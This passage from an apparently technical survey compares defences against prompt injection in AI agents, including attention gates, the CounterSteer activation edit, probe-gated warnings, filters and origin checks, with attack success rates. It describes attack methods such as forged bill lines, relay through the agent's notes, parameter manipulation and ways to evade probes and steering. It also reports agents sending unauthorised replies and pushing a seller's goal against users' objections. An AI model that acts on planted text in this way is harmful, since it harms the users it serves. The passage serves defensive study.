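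Reporting planted text also lets someone remove it. If the sales assistant silently ignores a hostile page in the company's wiki, the page stays there for employees and other assistants to read. *Bad Memory* (2026) studied instructions planted in files that an agent reads in every session. Anthropic's Opus model recognised a planted rule, refused to follow it and asked the user whether to delete it. Other models deleted the rule without asking, which removes the threat but could be a problem if a model mistakes a legitimate rule for a planted one.

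Reports matter most when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a chance $p$ of success, the assistant flags a share $d$ of the failed attempts, and the company blocks the attacker after the first flag. The attacker's chance of succeeding before then is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d}$$

With the rates in the table above, this gives 7% for the base model and 11% for the gated model. The gates more than halve the risk of each attempt, but the attacker gets more attempts. With only the gates that turn towards untrusted text, the figure is 1%. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally difficult, and it applies only to weak attacks. Against an attack that works 97% of the time on the base model, flags would come too late, and the gates would be far more valuable.

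The engineers may not have to choose, because the gates leave the original weights unchanged. The software could run the model a second time without the gates, give it no tools and use it only to report suspicious text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) offers some support for a separate check. Across 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it flagged when its only task was to detect them. The second run takes extra computation, and an attacker could try to deceive the checker too.

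### What the gates depend on

Like an attention boost, the gates work only if the software has marked the right text. Some sources mix trusted and untrusted text, so in their browser tests Shilov and colleagues had to separate fixed parts of the page, such as buttons, from posts that any visitor could write.

The model's own output creates another risk because it counts as trusted. If the assistant copies a planted command into its notes or summary, the copy is labeled as trusted at the next step. A tester can check for this by asking the assistant to quote a hostile page and then continuing the conversation.

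Correct labels don't stop retrieval poisoning, either, because the gates should still let the assistant use facts from untrusted text.

The method also needs standard attention, which computes a separate weight for every earlier token. Linear attention combines earlier tokens into a running summary, so there are no individual weights to gate. Many newer models mix the two. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest Qwen3.5 model it examined uses standard attention in only 15 of its 60 attention layers. Engineers could put gates in those 15, but the other 45 would still process untrusted text ungated.

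Finally, gating can conflict with tasks that require the assistant to follow outside instructions, such as the steps for installing a program. On AgentDyn, which has many such tasks, the gated Llama completed noticeably fewer than the undefended model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that this conflict has no general solution. For example, an email may say that a department head has approved a refund. If the assistant ignores all such claims, it will block some genuine refunds, but if it accepts them, an attacker can get a refund by making the same claim.

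They also show that a model trained to resist injected commands can still act without the user's authorisation. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, one of which said the assistant had permission to send replies. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply 54.0% of the time, and the SecAlign version 88.2%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian didn't test the gates. For actions such as refunds or replies, the company would be safer checking permission against its own records than relying on any claim in the email.

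## Applying a fixed edit to every tool result

CounterSteer, like the learned gates, relies on the serving software to identify which text came from a tool. It subtracts a fixed vector from the activations of every token in every tool result, rather than changing how attention heads weigh that text. The subtraction is meant to make the model less likely to treat any of the text as an instruction. The model's weights stay the same, and the software doesn't have to detect whether a tool result is hostile.

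### Finding the direction

Russinovich fits a separate vector for each model, in five steps:

1. Build paired episodes that share a task and a document but differ in the injected instruction. The instruction may claim no authority, some authority or the right to override everything before it, and the user may or may not have told the model to follow the document. Record the model's activations on the injected words and whether it obeyed.
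2. At each layer, average the activations for the injections that the model obeyed, do the same for those it resisted, and take the difference between the two averages.
3. Screen the candidates. A good direction comes out much the same when fitted on separate parts of the data, and it still separates obeyed from resisted injections at a level of claimed authority left out of the fitting.
4. Test whether the direction affects behaviour. Subtracting it should make the model obey fewer injections, and adding it should make the model obey more.
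5. Refit the direction on the full set of pairs, choose a dose that stops attacks without stopping the model from acting, and deploy it.

The fourth step matters most because a direction can predict obedience without controlling it. One candidate direction separated new attacks cleanly, but steering along it left attack success at 30%. Russinovich concludes that the direction reflected the model's decision but did not influence it.

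The directions that survived did change behaviour. Adding the vector raised attack success from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 62% to 83% in GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 106 billion parameters. This half of the test couldn't be completed on Gemma-4-31B because every attack already succeeded. The recipe also leaves some room for judgement. Russinovich kept GLM's direction because it passed the causal test, even though its agreement score in the screening was about 0.3, against a reference value of 0.7.

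### The edit

For each token in a tool result, the software replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h-\alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h-\alpha\sigma\hat d\rVert}$$

Here $\hat d$ is the direction for that layer, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the dose. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much the fitting texts vary along the direction, so a dose of 8 means a push of eight standard deviations. The bars denote a vector's length. Dividing by the new length and multiplying by the old one restores the activation's original length, so the edit only rotates it.

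An edit that treats every token alike also disturbs the harmless ones. Suppose activations have only two entries, the first of which lies along the direction. A planted token has the activation (6, 8) and an ordinary token on the same page has (0, 10), so both have length 10. With $\sigma$ at 1 and a dose of 4, the edit changes the planted token to (2, 8), and rescaling then gives (2.4, 9.7), which removes most of its instruction-like part. The same edit and rescaling change the ordinary token to (−3.7, 9.3), although it had no instruction-like part to remove.

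The deployed versions edit three layers in each model, at doses from 5 for Llama 3.1 8B to 12 for Qwen3-30B. Each model has its own scale, so a higher number doesn't mean a stronger defence.

### How the edit reaches the answer

The software makes the edit once, while the model is reading the tool result and before it starts its reply. As the model reads, it stores each token's keys and values at every layer, and it reuses them for every token it writes. An edit at layer 12 changes the keys and values that all later layers compute for that token. When the assistant decides whether to send an email, its attention heads read these edited keys and values. The system prompt and the user's request keep their original activations, because they come before the tool result and tokens attend only to earlier text. If a conversation contains no tool results, the control doesn't change the model's output.

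The earlier calculation for a vector added to every token gave a push through the values that didn't depend on attention. CounterSteer's push does depend on it, because only tool-result tokens carry the edit. Ignoring the rescaling, the edit adds

$$-\Big(\sum_{j\in T} a_{ij}\Big)\,\alpha\sigma\hat d\,W_{OV}$$

to an attention head's output at position $i$, where $T$ is the set of tool-result tokens. The push grows with the share of attention that goes to tool results. A long hostile page that draws attention away from the privacy rule therefore also brings more of the edit with it. An attention boost on the rule has the opposite problem, since it loses influence just when the page gains it. This reasoning covers only one route, because the edit also changes keys and the input to later feed-forward networks. A freeze test with hostile pages would show how much each route contributes.

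### Results on five models

Russinovich ran a fixed set of 180 AgentDojo attacks on each model, along with 56 ordinary tasks. Benign utility here is the number of ordinary tasks the model completes with the control, as a percentage of the number it completes without the control.

| Model | Attack success, no control | With CounterSteer | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
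| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

The reductions are large, and the same method worked on models from five developers. The attack rate on gpt-oss-20b was lower with the learned gates, but the undefended rate in those tests was half as high, so the two sets of attacks are too different to compare directly.

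Llama keeps 100% of the tasks it completes without any control, but this proves little because it completes only about 15 of the 56. For gpt-oss-20b, the 94.4% utility figure comes from a regrade that treats unusual spaces and dashes as ordinary ones. The original checker gave 85.2%, because the model sometimes wrote a different kind of space inside a string that had to match exactly. The regrade seems fair, since the model also did this without steering, but a company whose software needs exact strings would notice the difference.

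Ordinary tasks can also hide damage to the model's reading of tool results. Russinovich placed questions from standard tests inside tool results for gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy on school maths stayed at 91.2%, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, and the share of formatting instructions that the model followed fell from 67.2% to 52.0%. The last drop is partly intended, since those instructions sat in text that the model was supposed to treat as data. The multiple-choice drop is harder to justify, and it appeared only when the right answer was not the first option listed.

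Summaries also got slightly worse. A language-model judge compared summaries and messages written with the control on to those written without it, and rated them equivalent about 7–9 percentage points less often than two runs of the uncontrolled model. This looks like a mild case of the dropped content that Hermon and colleagues measured. For example, the sales assistant's summary of a web page might omit a fact it would otherwise include.

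Much of the loss of benign utility seems to come from the size of the added vector. In an earlier run on gpt-oss-20b, the fitted vector lowered benign utility by 14.5 points, while two random vectors of the same size lowered it by 21.8 and 27.3. Random vectors can also stop attacks. On one test set, attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time with the fitted vector and 19.1% with a matched random one. The fitted vector did better, but Russinovich tried too few random vectors there for the difference to be statistically significant.

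### Always on or switched on by a detector

An always-on edit doesn't rely on a detector that could miss an attack, as a gated control does, but its side effects apply to every harmless page. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest comparison of the two designs in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, where they tested one defence both ways.

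Their defence, AGRI, starts the model's reasoning with a short passage warning it about injections. In the gated version, a linear probe reads the model's activations just before each reply. If the estimated probability of an injection is above 0.5, the software inserts the passage and keeps doing so for the next three turns. AGRI is only partly an internal control, because it reads activations but acts by adding text. The team used AgentDojo settings where attacks were especially successful. Utility here is the percentage of ordinary tasks completed.

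| Model | Attack success: none | Always on | Gated | Utility: none | Always on | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
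| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

Gating barely reduced security and recovered most of the lost utility. On average, the models completed 77.4% of tasks with no defence, 65.9% with the warning always on and 75.9% with the gate. These results would be a strong case for gating if attackers never adapted to the probe.

Dong and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks, and the probe still detected nearly every attempt. However, the first attack kept whichever rewrites hijacked the agent, without trying to lower the probe's score. The second only added a sentence asking the model not to represent its awareness of the injection. Neither shows what happens when an attacker can refine attacks by testing them against the probe.

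Russinovich compared CounterSteer with AGRI and several other defences on the same AgentDojo cases. One of them, *CachePrune* by Wang, Wu and colleagues, is also always on. It finds neurons associated with following instructions and prunes them while the model stores the context. PromptGuard-2, PIGuard and a filter built on the DeBERTa model are separate classifiers that delete any tool message they flag. They aren't internal controls, but they involve the same choice as any gate. The adaptive columns give AutoDojo's success rates after six rounds of rewriting.

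| Defence | gpt-oss-20b: fixed attacks | Adaptive | Benign utility | Qwen3-30B: fixed attacks | Adaptive | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 67.3% | 100% | 48.9% | 73.0% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 17.5% | 90.6% | 7.2% | 18.8% | 94.1% |
| AGRI, gated | 6.2% | 14.3% | 78.0% | 10.0% | 41.1% | 100% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 30.5% | 88.7% | – | 55.8% | – |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 52.7% | 100% | 22.8% | 67.0% | 100% |
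| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 14.6% | 47.2% | 8.9% | – | 54.9% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 16.6% | 58.2% | 0.6% | 36.0% | 62.7% |

CounterSteer's figures for gpt-oss-20b differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from a second run.

A filter can fail by missing attacks or by deleting harmless messages. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless tool messages on either model but missed many attacks. PIGuard caught nearly all the fixed attacks on gpt-oss-20b but also deleted 56% of harmless messages. A low attack rate on one collection does not guarantee a low rate on another. PIGuard let through 0.6% of the fixed attacks on Qwen3-30B, but AutoDojo's starting texts, before any rewriting, succeeded 33.2% of the time.

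Even a correct detection can ruin the task if the filter then deletes the message. The sales assistant, for example, can't summarise a page that the filter has deleted. With PromptGuard-2 on gpt-oss-20b, the agent completed the user's task in 31.1% of attacked cases, compared with 55.1% without a defence and 71.6% with CounterSteer.

AGRI did poorly against adaptive attacks on Qwen3-30B because, according to Russinovich, the model often carried out the attack even after the probe had fired and the software had inserted the warning. A better detector wouldn't have helped in those cases, but a stronger response might have. The result therefore doesn't rule out a gate that switches on CounterSteer's edit. Nobody appears to have tested that combination.

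The comparison also depends on how well Russinovich rebuilt AGRI and CachePrune, since neither had a full public implementation. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich's version of AGRI kept 78.0% of benign utility. In the tests by Dong and colleagues, the gated version kept about 95% and the always-on version 79%. The rebuilt gate may have fired too often on harmless pages, which could explain the lower figure. If AGRI had kept about 95% in Russinovich's tests, it would have beaten CounterSteer on that model in all three columns.

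CounterSteer does have clearly lower overhead. It added no measurable delay to reading a prompt, whereas the rebuilt AGRI made the context about ten times longer because the model kept rereading its tools' results.

### Adaptive, white-box and replayed attacks

AutoDojo was the strongest of five adaptive attacks that Ma and colleagues tested with the same number of attempts against an undefended agent. It succeeded 52.4% of the time, and the next best succeeded 23.1% of the time. CounterSteer cut AutoDojo's success rate to about a quarter of its undefended level on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. AutoDojo also gained very little by rewriting its attack texts. On gpt-oss-20b, the starting texts already accounted for 14.7 of the 17.5 percentage points. CounterSteer did worst on banking tasks, where the user had authorised the agent to act on a document and a false bill could succeed without giving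 any instruction.

On Llama 3.1 8B, CounterSteer only reduced AutoDojo's success rate from 37.7% to 30.7%, and CachePrune did better at 25.2%. The recipe had passed its own tests on this model and halved the success rate of fixed attacks, so passing those tests doesn't guarantee much protection from an attacker who adapts. Gemma and GLM had no adaptive tests. Ma and colleagues expect AutoDojo to improve as the language model that writes its attacks improves, and nobody has run it against CounterSteer for more than six rounds.

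The other three tests used gpt-oss-20b. In the first, Russinovich tried 24 wordings of the attack in each of 18 cases where the attacker wanted the agent to call a tool the attacker had chosen. At least one wording worked in 3 cases, although only 0.7% of all attempts succeeded. With so few cases, the true share of cases in which at least one wording works could be anywhere from 6% to 39%. The wordings came from the same set of variations used to fit the vector, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar styles. It also had no matching run without CounterSteer, so it can't show how much of the resistance came from the control.

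Next, Russinovich gave a white-box attacker the exact vector and dose. The attacker used the defended model's gradients to search for extra text to put after each injection. It broke 2 of 52 cases, one of them with text that worked only when the control was on. This suggests the defence doesn't depend on keeping the vector secret, since knowing it didn't give the attacker a reliable method. The result is weaker evidence of robustness, because the search was poor. With the control off, the optimised attacks succeeded in only 22 cases, compared with 26 for the plain injections. CounterSteer hasn't been tested against a search improved by an AI agent, like the one that eventually broke most of the gated InjecAgent cases.

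The last test replayed 2,018 emails that had beaten other defences in the LLMail-Inject contest. Some had beaten more than one set of defences, so there were 2,052 trials. None succeeded with CounterSteer on, but only 128 had succeeded with it off, because people had written the emails to fool other models. CounterSteer could prevent a success only in those 128 trials, and zero successes out of 128 is consistent with a true success rate of up to 2.9%.

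The undefended success rate was low partly because the contest's prompt includes warnings about injections. In a sample of 256 trials, removing the warnings raised the success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%, so a replay without them would have been a harder test. At least 90% of the successful emails relied on forged conversation turns or tool calls, the kind of role confusion that CounterSteer targets. The replay is good evidence that CounterSteer works against that kind of attack, but none of the contestants had a chance to respond to this defence.

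### Why a fixed edit still depends on the text

The edit uses the same vector and dose for every page, but the activations it acts on vary from page to page. The dose works like a sensitivity setting. The next table shows how attack success and benign utility changed on gpt-oss-20b as Russinovich raised the dose. The utility figures use the original checker, so they are lower than the regraded ones.

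| Dose | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| 4.12 | 24.9% | 86.3% |
| 5.5 | 14.7% | 86.3% |
| 6.7 | 10.7% | 84.3% |
| 8.06 (deployed) | 8.5% | 82.0% |

Each increase in dose stopped some attacks that had succeeded at the previous one. But the engineers can't keep raising the dose, because benign utility also falls. On Qwen3-30B, raising the dose from 12 to 14 reduced attack success from 9.4% to 3.3% but increased the loss of benign utility from 5.4 points to 19.6.

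A higher dose may not help if an attack works through something other than the chosen direction. Russinovich fitted the vectors largely on injections that claimed authority, and such attacks lost 65–79% of their success when the control was on. A bare instruction with no such claim lost only 34%. The control failed most clearly against attacks that changed one detail of a legitimate action, such as an address. Some of the most effective wordings for these attacks were mild corrections. An attacker can still look for wording that works despite the edit, even though CounterSteer has no detector to evade.

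Text could also weaken the edit by making its own activations longer. If the planted token in the earlier example were (12, 16) instead of (6, 8), the same push would leave 45% of its length along the direction instead of 24%, because doubling the length has the same effect as halving the dose. Russinovich tried 14 ways of writing text to exploit this, and the best lengthened the activations of the instruction's tokens by only 0.6%. On one set of attacks, a 25% increase would have raised success from 9.6% to 59.6%.

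Nobody has yet tried the more obvious attack, which is to search for injected text that works while keeping its projection onto the vector low. A tester with the published vectors could do this by starting from mild wordings and recording the projection alongside the success rate. Successful attacks clustered at low projections would mean the direction is incomplete, while a cluster at high projections would mean the edit is too small.

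### Evidence from other groups

No one appears to have independently replicated CounterSteer, though Russinovich has released the vectors, the code and the models' individual answers, so others could try. The closest separate evidence is in *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents*, which studies attacks hidden in tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8B, fixed vectors substantially changed how well the model resisted these attacks. The difference-in-means vector often worked by making the attack less prominent to the model, and the gains didn't come simply from more refusals. That fits Russinovich's account of the mechanism, but the study used only one model, and CounterSteer doesn't edit tool descriptions.

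The blog post *Steering Role Confusion* suggests, as future work, lowering the user-like signal wherever a tool result has an unusually high amount of it. This would be similar to CounterSteer, but the edit would be conditional. It may not work on models such as Qwen3-30B, where steering that signal didn't change attack success.

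## Testing agents that act over many steps

CounterSteer edits each tool result once, as the model reads it. An agent may read dozens of results before it finishes a task, and text from an early one can affect everything it does later. Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant to pay the electricity bill using the payment details in a file. The genuine bill is for $1,810, but an attacker with access to the file has added a second line, a $300 connection fee payable to a different account. After the agent opens the file, the false line stays in its context while it works out what the company owes and makes the payments.

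Untrusted text accumulates over a task with many steps. In the earlier example, the privacy rule had a weight of 1 and the other text a weight of 4, so a fourfold boost gave the rule half of the attention. If that other text is the first tool result and each later result adds another 4, the rule's share falls to 4/44, or 0.09, by the tenth result. The agent also writes plans and summaries that repeat some of what it has read.

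An edit can keep affecting the model for as long as the text where it was made stays in context. An edit at step 2 can still influence step 20 because the model keeps reusing its stored keys and values. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that relies on this reuse, editing the stored keys and values to steer later output without further intervention.

An attacker also gets more chances to inject text when an agent acts over many steps. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that can inject text at several points in one task and revise each injection based on how the agent responded to earlier ones. It succeeded in 41.3% of cases against an undefended Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 13.1% for fixed attacks on a smaller set. The team then trained the agent against a changing population of attackers, which cut the rate to 25.8%. Fine-tuning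 on examples of safe task completion reduced it to 0.2%. This defence retrains the model, so it isn't an internal control, but the attacker would be useful for testing one. AutoDojo rewrites its attacks between runs, and neither CounterSteer nor the learned gates appears to have been tested against an attacker that adapts within a run.

### The right tool with the wrong argument

In parameter manipulation, the agent calls the tool the user wanted but gives it a value the attacker chose. For example, when asked to pay an electricity bill, the agent might send the money to the attacker's account. A monitor that looks only for unexpected tool calls would miss this.

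Russinovich tried 24 wordings of this kind of attack on each of 18 cases with gpt-oss-20b.

| Defence | Cases broken by at least one wording | Share of all attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 of 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 of 18 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 of 18 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 of 18 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer more than halved the attack success rate per attempt, but that is little help against an attacker with 24 tries. The successes were also very unevenly spread across the 18 cases. Five cases withstood every wording, while in the other 13 about ten wordings worked on average. If every attempt had had an independent 30.3% chance, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded in every case.

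With only 18 cases, the 95% ranges are wide (49–88% for CounterSteer and 1–26% for SecAlign), but they don't overlap. SecAlign was trained on the same families of wording, so it might do worse on unfamiliar ones.

The count also depends on what the tester calls a success. The 13 cases include any in which the attacker's content influenced the targeted argument. When Russinovich required the attacker's exact text, CounterSteer failed in only 1 of 18 cases. A thief needs the exact account number, but a slightly altered product name might still serve an attacker's purpose. CounterSteer also did much better when the attacker didn't search for a wording that worked. On a held-out set of fixed attacks, it reduced parameter manipulation in GLM-4.5-Air from 80.8% to 1.9%.

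To find out why the search succeeded, Russinovich trained linear probes to predict whether the model would use the attacker's value. Probes on the injected text had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, and probes between that text and the start of the reply did no better. Probes at the point where the model wrote the argument had an AUROC of 0.82–0.90. The model typically quoted the injected sentence in its reasoning before adopting it, and wrote the attacker's value about 1,300 characters into its output.

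This suggests that CounterSteer edits the text before the relevant decision exists in a form it can remove. But steering later didn't help either. Editing every step of the output in the direction the late probes had found left 4 successful attacks out of 65, compared with 5 without the edit. When Russinovich combined the early and late edits, the search still broke 11 of the 18 cases. The late signal may only reflect a decision the model has already made. Linear probes can also miss information that a model stores nonlinearly, so the decision may exist earlier than these measurements suggest. A tester should record activations both on the tool result and where the model writes each argument.

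### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

The employee told the assistant to follow the payment details in the bill. This gave the bill some delegated authority over the assistant's actions, and an attacker who can edit the bill can use that authority.

Russinovich sorted the 180 AgentDojo cases by the user's request alone, so that the same split applied to every defence. In nine user tasks, which account for 36 cases, the user delegates authority to something the agent retrieves. On gpt-oss-20b, every attack that still succeeded with CounterSteer was in this group. In the 141 other scored cases, attack success fell from 39.0% to zero, with an upper limit of 2.7% on the true rate.

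CounterSteer helped with delegated tasks. The published rates imply that about 29 of the 36 cases failed without it and 14 with it. But Russinovich found that the signal CounterSteer removes was weak or absent when the user had authorised the document. In the transcripts, agents were acting on the user's permission rather than confusing the document with the user.

The idea for the split came after the results, although the sorting rule didn't use them. SecAlign's results provide some support for the split. In a separate comparison with a shorter output limit, 9 attacks succeeded against SecAlign and 12 against CounterSteer, all involving delegated authority. SecAlign's advantage on parameter manipulation therefore didn't carry over. On banking tasks, AutoDojo adapted its attacks to each defence and succeeded 47% of the time against SecAlign and 46% against CounterSteer. The successful attack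 was a false line item on a bill.

A source gate has trouble separating the genuine account on the bill from the false one because both lines come from the same file. Suppose one attention head gives the employee's request a weight of 5, the genuine account 3 and the false account 2. A gate that cuts untrusted weights to a tenth raises the request's share from 0.50 to 0.91. The genuine account's share falls from 0.30 to 0.05, and the false one's from 0.20 to 0.04. The head now attends less to the bill, but the ratio between the accounts is still 3 to 2.

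A fixed edit has the same limitation. Before rescaling, it subtracts the same vector from both lines, so if their activations are $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$(h_1-\alpha\sigma\hat d)-(h_2-\alpha\sigma\hat d)=h_1-h_2$$

The edit might still help if the false line read like a command, but a plain charge on a bill may contain very little of the signal that the edit removes.

### Injections that pass through the model's own text

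In a relay attack, the agent copies planted text into its own notes or summary and acts on the copy later. CounterSteer edits only tool results, so it never edits the copy directly. The learned gates also miss the copy because they treat the model's output as trusted.

Russinovich tried relays across turns in 18 cases, and none succeeded with or without a defence, so the test can't show whether CounterSteer stops them. CounterSteer did reduce the copying that starts a relay from 7 of 24 cases to none, which would block some relays. Relays within a single turn succeeded too few times to support a conclusion. The threat remains essentially untested, although the quoting seen in parameter manipulation shows that planted text can influence an action through the model's own reasoning.

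A better test would start with relay attacks that succeed when the control is off. The tester can also measure the two steps separately, first recording how often the agent copies the planted text into its notes, then starting new runs with the copy already there and recording how often the agent obeys it. If the control reduces copying but not obedience, an attacker needs only one copy to get through. Relabelling copied text as untrusted might help, but the software would have to detect paraphrases as well as exact quotations.

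### Steering that builds up over a conversation

A control can also degrade over time without an attacker. When engineers add a vector to every token the model writes, the altered keys and values of earlier tokens and the steered text itself both influence later tokens. A small tendency to repeat a phrase can therefore reinforce itself.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this in 20-turn conversations with Qwen3-8B. They steered the model towards five concepts and measured how many replies were both fluent and related to the intended concept.

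| Method | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steering vector (difference of averages) | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which adjusts activations in several layers | 52% | 37% |
| Instruction in the system prompt, no steering | 91% | 71% |
| Their method, CCS | 93% | 80% |

The ordinary vector produced repetition loops. CCS is meant to remove incidental features, such as topic or writing style, from the vector. It keeps directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts do. In a separate test, the team took about 90% of the training examples from one group of topics. The score then fell by 46% with an uncorrected vector and by 12% with CCS. Unwanted features could plausibly compound over a conversation, but the experiment didn't test whether they caused the repetition.

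*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder problem in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave the model a malicious system prompt and used steering to restore its honesty or compassion. Steering with a fixed vector remained effective in both tests but caused the most repetition. Coherence held up over five turns of honesty steering but declined over ten turns of compassion steering.

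Selective steering did better. One version measures a token's projection $\rho$ onto the steering direction and acts only if it is below a threshold $m$:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha(m-\rho)\hat v$$

With $m$ at 0 and $\alpha$ at 1, a token at −3 moves to +3, while a token at 2 stays there. This method preserved coherence and caused the least repetition. But the threshold is also a detector, so hostile text might be able to keep a token just above it. The tests used ordinary conversation and didn't check for this.

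CounterSteer's effects should accumulate less because it doesn't edit the model's output. If tool results accumulate and their share of attention grows from 0.2 to 0.6, CounterSteer's direct effect through the attention values triples, but it can't grow further once the share reaches 1. Effects through later layers could still build up, and only a long test would reveal them.

To find the source of drift, a tester can stop a steered conversation at turn 20, keep the text and recompute all the stored keys and values with the control off. If the next reply returns to normal, the edits stored in the old keys and values caused the drift. If the drift continues, the steered text is enough to sustain it. The tester should also try several doses in the agent itself, because one dose isn't enough to tell whether the control has weakened or needs a different dose.

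### How the two designs did on AgentDyn

Both designs sharply reduced attacks on AgentDyn, where many tasks require following outside instructions. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the control, as a percentage of the number it completed without it.

| Model and control | Attack success without the control | With it | Ordinary tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, learned gates | 18.5% | 1.4% | 54% |
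| gpt-oss-20b, CounterSteer | 39.3% | 3.1% | about 90% |
| Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer | 48.2% | 2.1% | – |
| GLM-4.5-Air, CounterSteer | 15.6% | 6.7% | 78.8% |

The gated Llama completed 18.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 33.7%, or roughly 11 of 60 instead of 20. If each task ran once, the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance could explain much of it. Shilov and colleagues found a similar fall across the 560 attacked cases, from 30.9% to 18.4%. Those cases reuse the same tasks, so they aren't independent evidence, but they make a chance result less likely. SecAlign raised completion of ordinary tasks to 41.7% and had an attack success rate of 5.4%. A company whose agent often has to follow documents might reasonably prefer SecAlign, despite its weakness against adaptive attacks.

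The two teams used different models, so the table doesn't show that CounterSteer is better than the gates. On gpt-oss-20b, the gates did about as well as SecAlign. CounterSteer's loss on GLM-4.5-Air is also notable because the method caused no measured drop in performance on ordinary tasks in AgentDojo.

### Checking where each argument came from

System-level defences limit what an agent can do even if an injection has misled the model. For example, they can check the account number in a proposed payment without examining the model's reasoning.

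CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and records the source of every value the program handles. A policy then determines which values may reach a sensitive tool. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, where it completed no tasks. They argue that a policy that excludes all outside sources also blocks tasks that need information from them.

ROPE lets the permitted sources depend on the request. Before deployment, its operators list the tools that can change something and the arguments that could cause harm, such as the recipient of a payment. For each task, a language model that sees only trusted information chooses a rule for each argument. A value may have to come from the user's request, an authenticated sender the user named, or protected fields in the user's own records. Before the tool runs, ordinary code checks that the value appears in one of the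 permitted texts:

$$\mathrm{Adm}(m)=\{v : v \text{ occurs whole in some text that rule } m \text{ accepts}\}$$

If the recipient isn't in this set, ROPE blocks the payment. Rewording the false bill to be more persuasive doesn't help the attacker, because the check only looks for the account number in trusted text. Relaying the number through the agent's notes doesn't help either, because those notes never become a trusted source. This guarantee assumes that the platform correctly identifies senders and protects its records, and that the operators have listed every harmful argument.

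The outcome for the electricity bill depends on whether the company has a trusted record of the supplier's account:

| Control | Supplier's account appears only in the bill | Supplier's account is also in protected records |
|---|---|---|
| Source gate | Doesn't distinguish the two accounts | Doesn't distinguish the two accounts |
| Fixed edit | Doesn't distinguish the two accounts | Doesn't distinguish the two accounts |
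| Origin check | Blocks both payments | Can allow the genuine payment and block the false one |

The first column closely matches one of ROPE's failures on AgentDyn. The user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and ROPE blocked the payment because the genuine account number appeared only in the bill. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after ROPE blocked something, 83 were of this kind. The amount is harder to check than the account. Checking the recipient would not catch a false charge that increased the total owed to the genuine supplier, and a total that the agent calculated might not appear in any document.

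On AgentDyn, ROPE held attack success to 0.2–0.3% across four agent models. GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of ordinary tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without it. When Ma and colleagues required every value to come from the user's request, completion fell to 18.3%. When they allowed any value the agent had seen, completion was 35.0%, but attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time. Much of ROPE's usefulness therefore comes from choosing the rule for each task. AutoDojo gained almost nothing by adapting its wording, and attacks spread over several steps never succeeded on the three models tested.

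The good results depend partly on a strong model choosing the rules. With three cheaper models in that role, attacks succeeded 1.6–5.8% of the time. Forbidding them to loosen any default rule stopped all the attacks, but ordinary task completion fell to 15.0–18.3%.

Origin checks leave several decisions to the agent's model. Across all fixed-attack tests, 51 attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely up to text that an attacker could write.

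Harmful advice can also build up over a conversation. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, a product's seller controlled only the text about that product, and the simulated user made the final choice. In one of three test environments, the seller's text increased how often simulated users chose the product by an average of 77.4 percentage points. In longer conversations, the agent could keep promoting the seller's goal after the user objected and adapt its reasons to each concern. If the agent only gives advice, an origin check has nothing to block.

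An internal control might help with these cases, and an origin check could protect account numbers that the internal control can't verify. Russinovich recommends combining CounterSteer with a system like ROPE but didn't test the combination. A test of the combination should include harmful messages and delegated values, since testing payment recipients alone would mostly measure ROPE.

### Whether agents will always fall for injections

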